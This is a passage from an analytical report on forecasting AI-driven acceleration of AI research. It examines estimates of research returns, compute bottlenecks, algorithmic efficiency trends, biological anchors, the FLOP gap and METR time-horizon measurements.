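*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made the approach well known by comparing the number of American researchers with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In that dataset, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15% between 1948 and 2014, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Over the whole period, research input rose nearly 30-fold and productivity about 2.5-fold. Dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research input gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got 0.32 with a slightly different calculation.

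Erdil and colleagues then fitted the whole law of motion to the same data, adding random shocks and choosing the exponents that make the observed history most likely. Their best fit puts λ at 1.33 and φ at 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51, so each exponent is uncertain by roughly half its value. Their estimate of the ratio λ/φ is more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive. The separate exponents are harder to estimate because the number of researchers and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 annual observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. This imprecision matters for models of AI because the strength of an acceleration depends on λ − φ, not on the ratio.

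A more basic problem is that Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). They say that anyone who believes researchers drove this growth must believe it for reasons outside the dataset, though they don't claim that research is useless. Dividing one growth rate by another can't reveal this problem, because it gives a number whether or not researchers had an effect.

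The division can also mislead when input growth has recently changed. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the growth rate of research staff jumps from 25% to 86% a year. (All rates in this section compound continuously, so 69% a year is a doubling.) Efficiency growth responds gradually, and after three years it would have reached only about half of its new steady rate. The division would then give an r of about 1 when the true r is 2. Staff at the leading AI laboratories grew at about 86% a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so this effect alone may make estimates from those years too low.

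### Hardware

Davidson divided growth rates in this way for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The output is computation per dollar, and the input is research labour, not money. Using data from 2006 to 2022, he estimated r at about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. An r of 5.2 implies that each doubling of cumulative research multiplies computation per dollar by 2^5.2, or about 37. The range implies multiples from about 20 to 137.

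The high r of 5.2 reflects slow growth in research labour, the denominator, as much as fast growth in computation per dollar, the numerator. If computation per dollar rises by 30% a year, roughly the rate Tadepalli cites for recent AI hardware, an r of 5.2 corresponds to research labour growing by only about 5% a year. If a broader or better count of research labour showed growth of 7.5%, r would fall to 3.5, below the whole published range.

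Deciding which researchers to count is hard. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they saw no way to build a data series covering all the relevant research. GPUs similarly draw on research in chip design, optics and materials science. Guzey and colleagues (2021) objected that Bloom and colleagues' findings change under other reasonable measures of research input, especially for Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Erdil and colleagues think their own failure to find a significant link between input and output strengthens this criticism.

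Even so, the estimate of r for hardware would have to be about five times too high for the true value to be below 1, the threshold between fading and self-sustaining progress. No plausible correction is that large, though smaller ones would change how much cheaper computation becomes.

### Software

Estimates for software are close to that threshold. The cleanest data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that its developers have updated continually. Erdil and colleagues measured its efficiency gains between 2013 and 2024 as the reduction in computation needed to play at a given strength. Because efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, they used a version of the law of motion that allows for sudden jumps, and again fitted it by maximum likelihood. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, there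 is about a one in eight chance that r exceeds 1. But chess is a narrow problem, and data from a single engine may be weak evidence about research on general AI systems.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for AI itself, in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field as the research input and earlier estimates of algorithmic progress as the output. Because they had so little data, they relied on Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. The central estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

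Two reports from Forethought, a research organization, give estimates of the returns to research. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* compares how quickly efficiency doubled in several domains with how quickly research input grew, which gives values between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on evidence from computer vision.

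| Study | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers as input | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers as input | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled efficiency rates, laboratory staff as input | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

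The agreement between these central values is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them draw on the same few measurements of algorithmic progress and can share the same errors. The two vision estimates rest on nearly the same evidence.

Paper counts are also a poor proxy for research. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. A count of laboratory staff leaves out the academic research that the laboratories build on, which has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories. Including it would slow the growth of measured input and raise r. Their data on output are even more limited. They had only an average rate of progress for each field and had to assume that it was constant, although reasoning models may have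 sped up progress.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless treat the central values of r from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, 1.2 to 1.9, as evidence that full automation could radically accelerate AI progress. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The strength of this evidence depends on what the efficiency figures measure and on whether researchers alone produced the gains.

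### How fast algorithms improve

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ enormously, in part because they describe different things. Tadepalli collects most of the ones that matter here:

| What got cheaper | Period | Yearly improvement | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | roughly 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
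| Computation to reach a fixed score on science questions, when running a model | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Price of reaching a fixed test score | recent years | 9- to 900-fold | – |

The top two rows concern training efficiency, the kind of efficiency that matters for reaching the training requirement, T. The language-model figure comes from 231 models, across which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.

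A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration with the stock of chips held fixed. Its r should include inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers those chips can run. The 3.2-fold rate for inference efficiency comes from the prices of a small group of open-weight models over about a year and a half, after removing the effect of better hardware. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight in his pooled rate of 2.5-fold a year. The other half goes to measurements of training efficiency, which are steadier and cover a longer period but don't measure inference efficiency.

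Prices have fallen much faster than efficiency has improved. Better hardware (about 1.3-fold a year) and better algorithms (about 3.2-fold) would together cut prices roughly fourfold a year, but even the slowest raw decline is ninefold. Some of the difference comes from sellers' margins. Some also comes from training small models for longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost, or from training them on the outputs of larger models (distillation). According to estimates that Tadepalli cites, a developer can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training. That helps users, but it shifts computation from running the model to training it, and with a fixed stock of chips, the extra training leaves less computation for other uses. Reaching a fixed test score also gets cheaper when developers learn to train for that test.

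Catch-up also differs from progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less computation for training. A follower knows that the goal is attainable and has some idea of how the leader reached it, while the leader had little reason to economize on computation the first time. The computation required can therefore fall very steeply between a first achievement and its imitation without the frontier moving any faster. Using a catch-up rate as the numerator of r would also require counting the leader's research as input, since the follower benefited from it.

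If we set aside prices and catch-up, the main estimates cluster around a threefold improvement a year, but their intervals run from 1.4-fold to 8-fold. That range changes r by a factor of about six, not counting uncertainty about the research input.

### Gains from researchers or gains from bigger experiments

While AI laboratories hired researchers, they also bought far more computing power, much of which researchers use for experiments. Gains that seem to come from more researchers may instead come from larger or more numerous experiments. The historical data cannot cleanly separate the two effects, just as the productivity data could not separate λ from φ, because in both cases the relevant quantities grew together.

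Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters using data on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. They estimate continuously compounded annual growth of about 85% for staff, 130% for spending on computation, and 110% for algorithmic efficiency, which means efficiency tripled each year. They assume that experiments account for two thirds of research input, because computation makes up about that share of research spending and a cost-minimizing firm would spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. On that assumption, research input grew by 0.67 × 130 + 0.33 × 85, or about 115% a year, which gives an r of 0.96.

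This r is the return to doubling staff and experiments together. In a software intelligence explosion, only the AI workforce grows, while the chips for experiments stay fixed. If experiments have a weight of ε in research input, a doubling of labour alone raises research input by a factor of only 2^(1 − ε), and the return that has to exceed 1 is (1 − ε) × r. Applying other weights to the same growth rates gives:

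| Weight of experiments, ε | r for staff and computation together | Return to labour with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 1/6 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The answer to whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration therefore changes once experiments make up about a sixth of research input, and Ho and Whitfill think the share is probably much larger. If experiments have a weight of two thirds, the paper-based estimates must be divided by three, which puts every central value below the threshold of 1. The central value for language models becomes 0.63, although the top of its interval is still slightly above the threshold, at 1.07.

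The calculation assumes an intermediate degree of substitution (σ = 1), so adding labour always increases output, but less than proportionally. It also assumes that each input's share of spending reflects its contribution, which depends on companies minimizing their costs. A company that buys chips before it needs them or competes for scarce researchers may not be doing so.

Growing computing power may also have helped by letting researchers look for algorithms that nobody could have tried at smaller scales. Davidson, in comments on his own estimates, argues that researchers may have been finding the easy gains at each new scale, which they could not keep doing if hardware were fixed. He also argues against cutting r too far, because the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew too, so more computation did not mean more experiments of that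 size. His median estimate was about 3 after accounting for the extra computation for experiments, but before adjusting for fixed scale.

### Improvements that pay only at large scale

Some algorithms save a larger fraction of the computation in larger training runs. Suppose a new method breaks even with the old one in a run of 10^18 operations, and its advantage grows with the tenth root of the size of the run. It then cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.6 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^24. A company that adopts the method and then moves from runs of 10^20 operations to runs of 10^24 will see its measured efficiency rise 2.5-fold without any new discovery.

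Much of the historical gain in efficiency may have depended on scale. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to frontier scale. They could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Over eleven years, that remainder is an improvement of 9% a year, while the usual estimates are close to a tripling each year.

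The 9% rate is better read as a floor on how fast algorithms will improve each year once the supply of chips stops growing. A laboratory with today's chips already works at a very large scale, so it would still benefit from new methods that help only at that scale. But it would lose the automatic gains from moving existing methods to larger runs, and perhaps the fresh supply of easy discoveries that Davidson describes. The extrapolation from small retrained models to frontier runs is also long, and Tadepalli's source gives no uncertainty interval for it.

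Scale-dependence is also a problem for growth models that use these numbers. Effective compute applies the same efficiency factor to small and large training runs, a simplification that Epoch AI lists among GATE's limitations. If the gains come mainly from scale-dependent methods, a developer with little computing power benefits less from the same algorithms than the models imply. In that case, slower hardware growth would also slow measured software progress, even if research effort stayed the same.

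### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumes that σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing power for experiments and cognitive labour, not between tasks as in GATE. If σ is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiments by designing and choosing them better, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > φ. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research input, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if φ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative φ fairly implausible.

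Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the estimate of σ depends on how companies responded. If a company responds to a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computation by using 20% more computation per employee, σ is 2; if it uses only 5% more, σ is 0.5. They estimated σ by regressing the logarithm of computation per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to the price of computation.

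That gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make computation and labour strong substitutes. They then replaced raw computation with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its frontier models. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

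Both results come from the same companies in the same years, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how research works. Whitfill and Wu see points in favour of each. The data for the raw-computation version are somewhat better, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the coefficient on prices, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

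The paper describes the results of several checks as qualitatively similar. With DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But one check, which calculates the price of computation differently, lowers the raw-computation estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The new estimate is below the critical value of 1, but not statistically distinguishable from it. The finding of strong substitution is therefore less secure than the small standard error in the main regression suggests.

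The data on computing power for research are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, which put research at a third of the computation used for training, and they applied that proportion to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments per company constant, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. They acknowledge that the near-zero estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the true proportion has changed. The headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers.

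The further σ is below 1, the more it would constrain research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Davidson, uses a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. If labour and experiments start with equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would then speed up research by at most 2^(1/0.2), or about 30-fold. That limit would eventually stop an explosion, but only after a very large acceleration. With the ρ of −0.65 that GATE uses for tasks, the limit would be about 2.9-fold, and with a σ of zero there would be no speed-up.

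In a discussion of the essay, a commenter argued that the ratio of labour to computation in AI research has varied by orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long ago. Davidson found this persuasive and concluded that ρ should be above −0.2 in the simple model with raw computation. He considers the argument weaker when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has not grown in the same way.

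Another reply, from Forethought, is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. This holds for experiments of a given capability. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can repeat last year's frontier run with half the chips. But Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms increase effective compute for research and for frontier training in the same proportion. If a discovery must be tested at the size of the newest frontier run, the number of possible tests stays the same.

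The remaining way around limited compute is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a frontier model from a run a thousandth of its size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant factor of this kind, however large, doesn't change whether progress explodes. The factor would have to keep growing, for instance because better AI systems can extrapolate from ever smaller runs. Chan and colleagues report that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases and that more research could plausibly improve it, but they consider the evidence too limited to settle the question.

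Ho and Whitfill propose to test this by randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing the improvements they find. Random assignment would remove the correlation between staff and computation that confounds the historical data. But checking whether the improvements also work at frontier scale would require a training run of that size, which few organizations can afford.

### The width of the ranges, and the slowness of hardware

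Software returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so they depend on which two rates are used. The following table combines three efficiency growth rates with three measures of input, all from Tadepalli. The inputs are research and engineering staff across the whole sector (growing 23% a year), staff at frontier laboratories, and frontier staff combined with compute for experiments.

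| Yearly efficiency gain | Sector-wide staff | Frontier laboratory staff | Frontier staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model, 3.2-fold | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Training a model, 2.7-fold | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Scale-independent part only, 1.09-fold | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Some of these combinations deserve less weight than others. The sector-wide count includes many people whose work never reaches a frontier model, and the bottom row leaves out improvements that would still work on a large but fixed stock of chips. Most published intervals fall between about 0.4 and 4, and a much narrower range would be hard to justify. That range assumes that experiments grow in step with the workforce. If chips are fixed and experiments have a weight of two thirds, the range falls to between 0.13 and 1.3, which is mostly below the threshold. If σ is close to zero, r no longer determines the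 outcome.

Published estimates for hardware range from 4.3 to 7.1, a factor of less than two, while those for software span a factor of ten. The hardware range reflects one type of chip and one way of counting researchers, so 3 to 7 would be a more cautious range. The greater uncertainty about software also matters more, because the software range includes the threshold of 1.

Hardware research has higher returns than software research, but algorithms have recently improved faster. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, and the yearly multiple for algorithms has been two to three times as large. Returns measure progress per doubling of research, so the speed of progress also depends on how often research doubles. Frontier AI laboratories have doubled their staff in less than a year, while chip research, if r is 5.2, took about 14 years to double its input at the rate calculated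 above. If AI supplied the labour for both, hardware would gain more from each doubling.

Better chips have to be manufactured and installed before they add compute, and Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction cycles typically last years. Suppose a new chip does twice as much computation per dollar, takes two years to get from design to delivery, and then replaces a fifth of the existing stock each year at constant spending. Three years after the design is finished, the stock can do 20% more computation. Over the same three years, algorithms improving 2.7-fold a year would raise the effective compute of every existing chip about 20-fold.

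## Capability measurements: how much computing power each task needs

Returns to research determine how fast effective compute grows. The date of full automation also depends on how much it must grow, which nobody can observe because nobody has trained a system that can do every task. Davidson inferred the training requirement, T, from the human brain. More recent work starts from the tasks that AI systems can already complete.

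### Anchors from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on "biological anchors", natural processes whose computation might indicate how much an AI developer would need. The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs over the first 30 years of life, which Cotra estimated at about 10^24 FLOP, as cited by Epoch AI. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this implies about 10^15 operations per second. The highest anchor is the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than the lowest.

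Most of the other anchors assume an artificial network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, and estimate how much training it would need with the learning methods of 2020. Such a network needs far more examples than a child does, and each example takes more computation if the network has to work for hours before getting feedback on whether it succeeded. Davidson adopted Cotra's distribution for T, the amount of computation that would have let AI experts in 2020, after two to five years of experimenting with it, train AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks. His median is 10^36 FLOP, as much computation as a trillion brains perform in 30 years, which he calls "pretty large" in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

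Actual training runs use far less compute. If the compute used for the largest run has grown 4.5-fold a year since early 2025, the trend Tadepalli uses, it would have risen from 5 × 10^25 to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by October 2026.

Comparing these runs with T requires a common base year. Davidson's T is defined using 2020 algorithms, and GATE's using 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved by 0.4 OOMs a year between 2020 and 2025, the rate the slide deck assumes for the preceding decade, Davidson's median of 10^36 becomes 10^34 in GATE's units. GATE's default of 10^36.5 is therefore about 2.5 OOMs more demanding than Davidson's median, although the unadjusted figures differ by only 0.5 OOMs.

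| Requirement | FLOP, with 2025 algorithms | OOMs above the largest run at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^24 (at the brain's own efficiency) | −1.7 |
| GATE, low end | 10^33 | 7.3 |
| Davidson's median, converted | 10^34 | 8.3 |
| GATE, default | 10^36.5 | 10.8 |
| GATE, high end | 10^41 | 15.3 |

The lifetime anchor has already failed as a direct forecast of T, because developers have exceeded it by a factor of 50 without producing AI that could do every job. It is more useful as a limit on how efficient algorithms could become, since the brain learns with roughly that much computation. Epoch AI uses the 12 orders of magnitude between the lifetime anchor and Davidson's median as one of several rough guides to this limit.

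The comparison with brains is doubtful. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report says they would not be surprised if an artificial network matched the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex. Artificial networks have less noise, compute faster, and may learn by a better method. If the training data needed also shrinks in proportion to the network, a network 100 times smaller lowers T by 4 orders of magnitude.

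The reviewer also considers algorithms whose savings grow with scale, such as the Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM network design. A multiplier measured at 10^24 FLOP would understate the Transformer's saving at 10^36 FLOP by a factor of about 150. Three such transitions would increase the error to a factor of several million, so developers could reach T much sooner than measurements at today's scale imply. Added to the uncertainty about the brain, this makes it hard to call even GATE's range of 8 OOMs too wide.

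### Evidence for the FLOP gap

In his full report, Davidson estimates the FLOP gap at about 4 orders of magnitude, slightly more than in the slide deck, and considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He counts a task only once AI could "readily" do it, meaning organizations would profit from adapting their workflows to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He describes the gap's starting point, 20% of tasks, as fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

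T puts an upper limit on the gap. If full automation needs only 3 OOMs more effective compute than the largest existing run, and existing AI can't yet readily do even 20% of tasks, the gap must be smaller than 3 OOMs. A modeller who lowers T may therefore have to shrink the gap too.

The case for a small gap rests partly on brain size. Great apes have 7.5 to 9 billion neurons in the cortex and humans about 16 billion, according to the review. Davidson assumes that larger brains also learn from proportionally more data, so training compute rises with the square of brain size. The step from ape to human would then take only about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The reviewer finds some support for this assumption when comparing species but none when comparing people. Without it, estimates based on human brain size and intelligence halve.

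The reviewer also doubts that the small step from ape brains to human brains implies a small gap for AI. Primate brains share an architecture, so a scaled-up ape brain would probably overtake humans at most tasks at about the same time. AI has a different pattern of strengths and will likely become useful in many occupations long before it surpasses people in all of them.

Davidson also considered how performance rises with training compute within one domain, such as from a weak amateur to a champion in the board game Go. The reviewer's main objection is that the gap concerns the difference between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks for AI, which progress within one domain does not measure. AI crossed the whole human range in Go while it could not begin many other kinds of work. The range within Go can overstate the gap, because only the very best players earn a living from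 the game, or understate it, because it leaves out differences between domains.

The reviewer prefers an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. The height of the land is how hard a task is for AI relative to people, and its area is the value of the work. The FLOP gap is the difference in height between the first valuable land to flood and the last. Comparisons between domains, which measure this gap more directly, suggest that language tasks alone span at least 4 orders of magnitude, and that tasks requiring reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, may need another 4 or more. If the economy needs both kinds of task, the gap could exceed 8 orders of magnitude.

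The reviewer adds that Davidson's way of combining the evidence lowers his estimate, because he appears to average lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 1 OOM and another shows that it is at least 4, the gap is at least 4, but the average is 2.5. This criticism is correct if both arguments are sound, and it makes values above 4 OOMs more plausible than Davidson's central guess suggests. The evidence concerns only the two ends of the gap, and Davidson explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that he interpolates for AI that can do between 20% and 100% of tasks.

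### Measuring the length of tasks

METR measures the ability of AI models on tasks that people have timed. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks, of which 157 are in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five are research-engineering problems, and 66 are software actions that take a person less than a minute. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the longer tasks in the same computing environment that the AI agents use. It defines the length of each of these tasks as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success.

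METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12 hours. METR could establish only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Opus 4.6 estimate is therefore about the latest that those tasks can support.

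The horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time is 131 days when measured from 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days when measured from 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, notes that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to a constant error in the horizon. If METR had overestimated every horizon fourfold, correcting this would delay each milestone by two doublings, or about nine months at the 131-day pace. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 more than doubles the wait for every future milestone.

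The suite's task lengths are least reliable for long tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the latest models. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, only five have lengths that METR measured by timing people, and none of the measured lengths exceeds 18.5 hours. For the rest, METR relies on forecasts by people who know the task. The measured times are probably too short, because they come only from people who succeeded and METR paid bonuses for speed.

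The tasks also differ from ordinary work in that they have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and need little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy. The average task has about three of them, and none has more than eight. A horizon of 12 hours therefore means that an AI model succeeds about half of the time on well-specified, mostly technical tasks of that length, not that it can replace an employee for a day and a half.

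### From task length to the share of work

Growth models need the share of tasks that AI can perform, and a time horizon is a number of hours. Tadepalli converts one into the other for AI research with four assumptions:

- The time a human expert needs is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI.
- AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
- A task counts in proportion to the hours it takes, so a ten-hour task has ten times the weight of a one-hour task.
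- Beyond some length, the distribution of work hours has a Pareto tail with index k.

Under these assumptions, the share of work that only humans can do falls in proportion to (horizon)^−k. Each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, 1 − 2^(−k), and an eightfold rise leaves 8^(−k) of it. Since a Pareto tail has no end, some human work always remains, as in Korinek and Suh's long-tailed case.

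| k | Tasks behind the estimate | Remaining work automated per doubling | Human-only share left after an eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87 | Open-source software issues above 4 hours | 73% | 2% |
| 1.31 | METR tasks above 4 hours | 60% | 7% |
| 0.73 | METR tasks above 2 hours | 40% | 22% |
| 0.52 | METR tasks above 1 hour | 30% | 34% |

An eightfold rise takes about 13 months at a doubling time of 131 days. Over that period, the human-only share falls to about 7% of its former size if k is 1.31, Tadepalli's baseline, but only to about 34% at the low end of his range. The last three rows use the same 96 METR tasks and differ only in where the tail begins. If the distribution were exactly Pareto above one hour, all three cut-offs should give about the same k. The baseline uses only the 15 tasks above four hours, so chance alone could explain much of the difference in k.

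The baseline may be too high, because the sample contains no task above 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. Cutting off the longest tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, which raises the estimate of k. The open-source issues have the same problem, because developers in the original study were asked for issues of two hours or less.

Another dataset, GDPval, covers a wider range, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that take up to 605 hours. Tadepalli obtains an index of 1.34 from its published quartiles and maximum. This fit counts tasks rather than hours, as he notes, so it does not confirm his baseline, even though it seems to support it. If the number of tasks longer than T hours falls as T^−1.34, the hours they contain fall only as T^−0.34, because each remaining task is longer. With a k of 0.34, doubling the horizon would automate only 21% of the remaining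 work, and an eightfold rise would leave about half. GDPval's tasks have little to do with AI research, so 0.34 can't replace the baseline.

### How much of the growth came from software

Horizons grew while developers improved their algorithms and also bought much more computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to separate the two contributions. Their model treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, so its growth rate is

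growth of horizon = elasticity × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The estimate comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share algorithms. It uses directly measured horizons for the Llama models, as well as horizons inferred from benchmark scores. A single elasticity of about 0.45 fits both families reasonably well over four orders of magnitude of training compute, though the curve flattens somewhat at the top. Tenfold more effective compute therefore multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

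Given the elasticity and the growth of training compute, the equation implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year (1.27 in continuously compounded terms), with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year (1.50 in the same terms), so Tadepalli attributes 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or about 46%, of horizon growth to software. The interval for algorithmic efficiency gives a range of 31% to 71% for software's share. Two other decompositions that he cites give 40% and 52%.

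The 46% estimate describes the long-run trend, which was slower than recent growth. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows at 1.93 a year. If the elasticity and the growth of training compute stayed the same, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow at about 2.75 a year (1.93/0.454 − 1.50), and software would account for 65% of the total. That is a 16-fold improvement every year, far above the usual estimates of about threefold. More likely, new training methods changed the relation between compute and horizon, in which case an elasticity from older model families no longer applies.

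We can't predict from the 46% software share alone how fast the horizon would grow if the supply of chips stopped growing, because software progress may itself depend on compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only because laboratories run more experiments, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. When they add human researchers as an input, the same slowdown in compute still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Their model assumes that a software intelligence explosion can't happen, so this result isn't evidence against one.

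The elasticity k also gives a rough estimate of the FLOP gap from time horizons. In METR's sample, tasks of up to four hours make up 26% of all work hours, close to Davidson's starting point of 20%. Each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, and so multiplies the share of work that only humans can do by 2.8^(−k).

| k | From 26% to 90% of work hours | From 26% to 99% of work hours |
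|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 1.5 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |
| 0.52 | 3.7 OOMs | 7.9 OOMs |

The results cover much the same range as Davidson's 1 to 8 OOMs, although they don't use data about brains. The uncertainty here comes from how much work consists of very long tasks, and from how close to 100% AI must get before a modeller counts automation as full. The agreement only weakly supports Davidson's range, because METR's tasks are mostly software. An economy with more varied work would probably have a larger gap.

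### Ability, reliability and use

If the conversion is right, high measured ability should eventually show up in work. Tadepalli's tail begins at 4 hours, and tasks longer than that make up 74% of METR's work hours. At a horizon of 16 hours, four times as long, the human-only share should be 0.74 × 4^(−1.31), or about 12%, so AI could do 88% of the hours. With a k of 0.52 instead of 1.31, it could do 64%.

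Anthropic's own measurements are much lower. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright (September 2026) divide the company's research and development into 378 categories, weight them by staff time, and rate how far AI has automated each. They report that Claude, under human supervision, "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the measure is not independent. It has also published only aggregate shares, so Tadepalli could not use them to test his conversion. The share is higher when measured by code written. *When AI Builds Itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but an engineer can still choose the problem, divide it into pieces and check the result when AI writes nearly every line.

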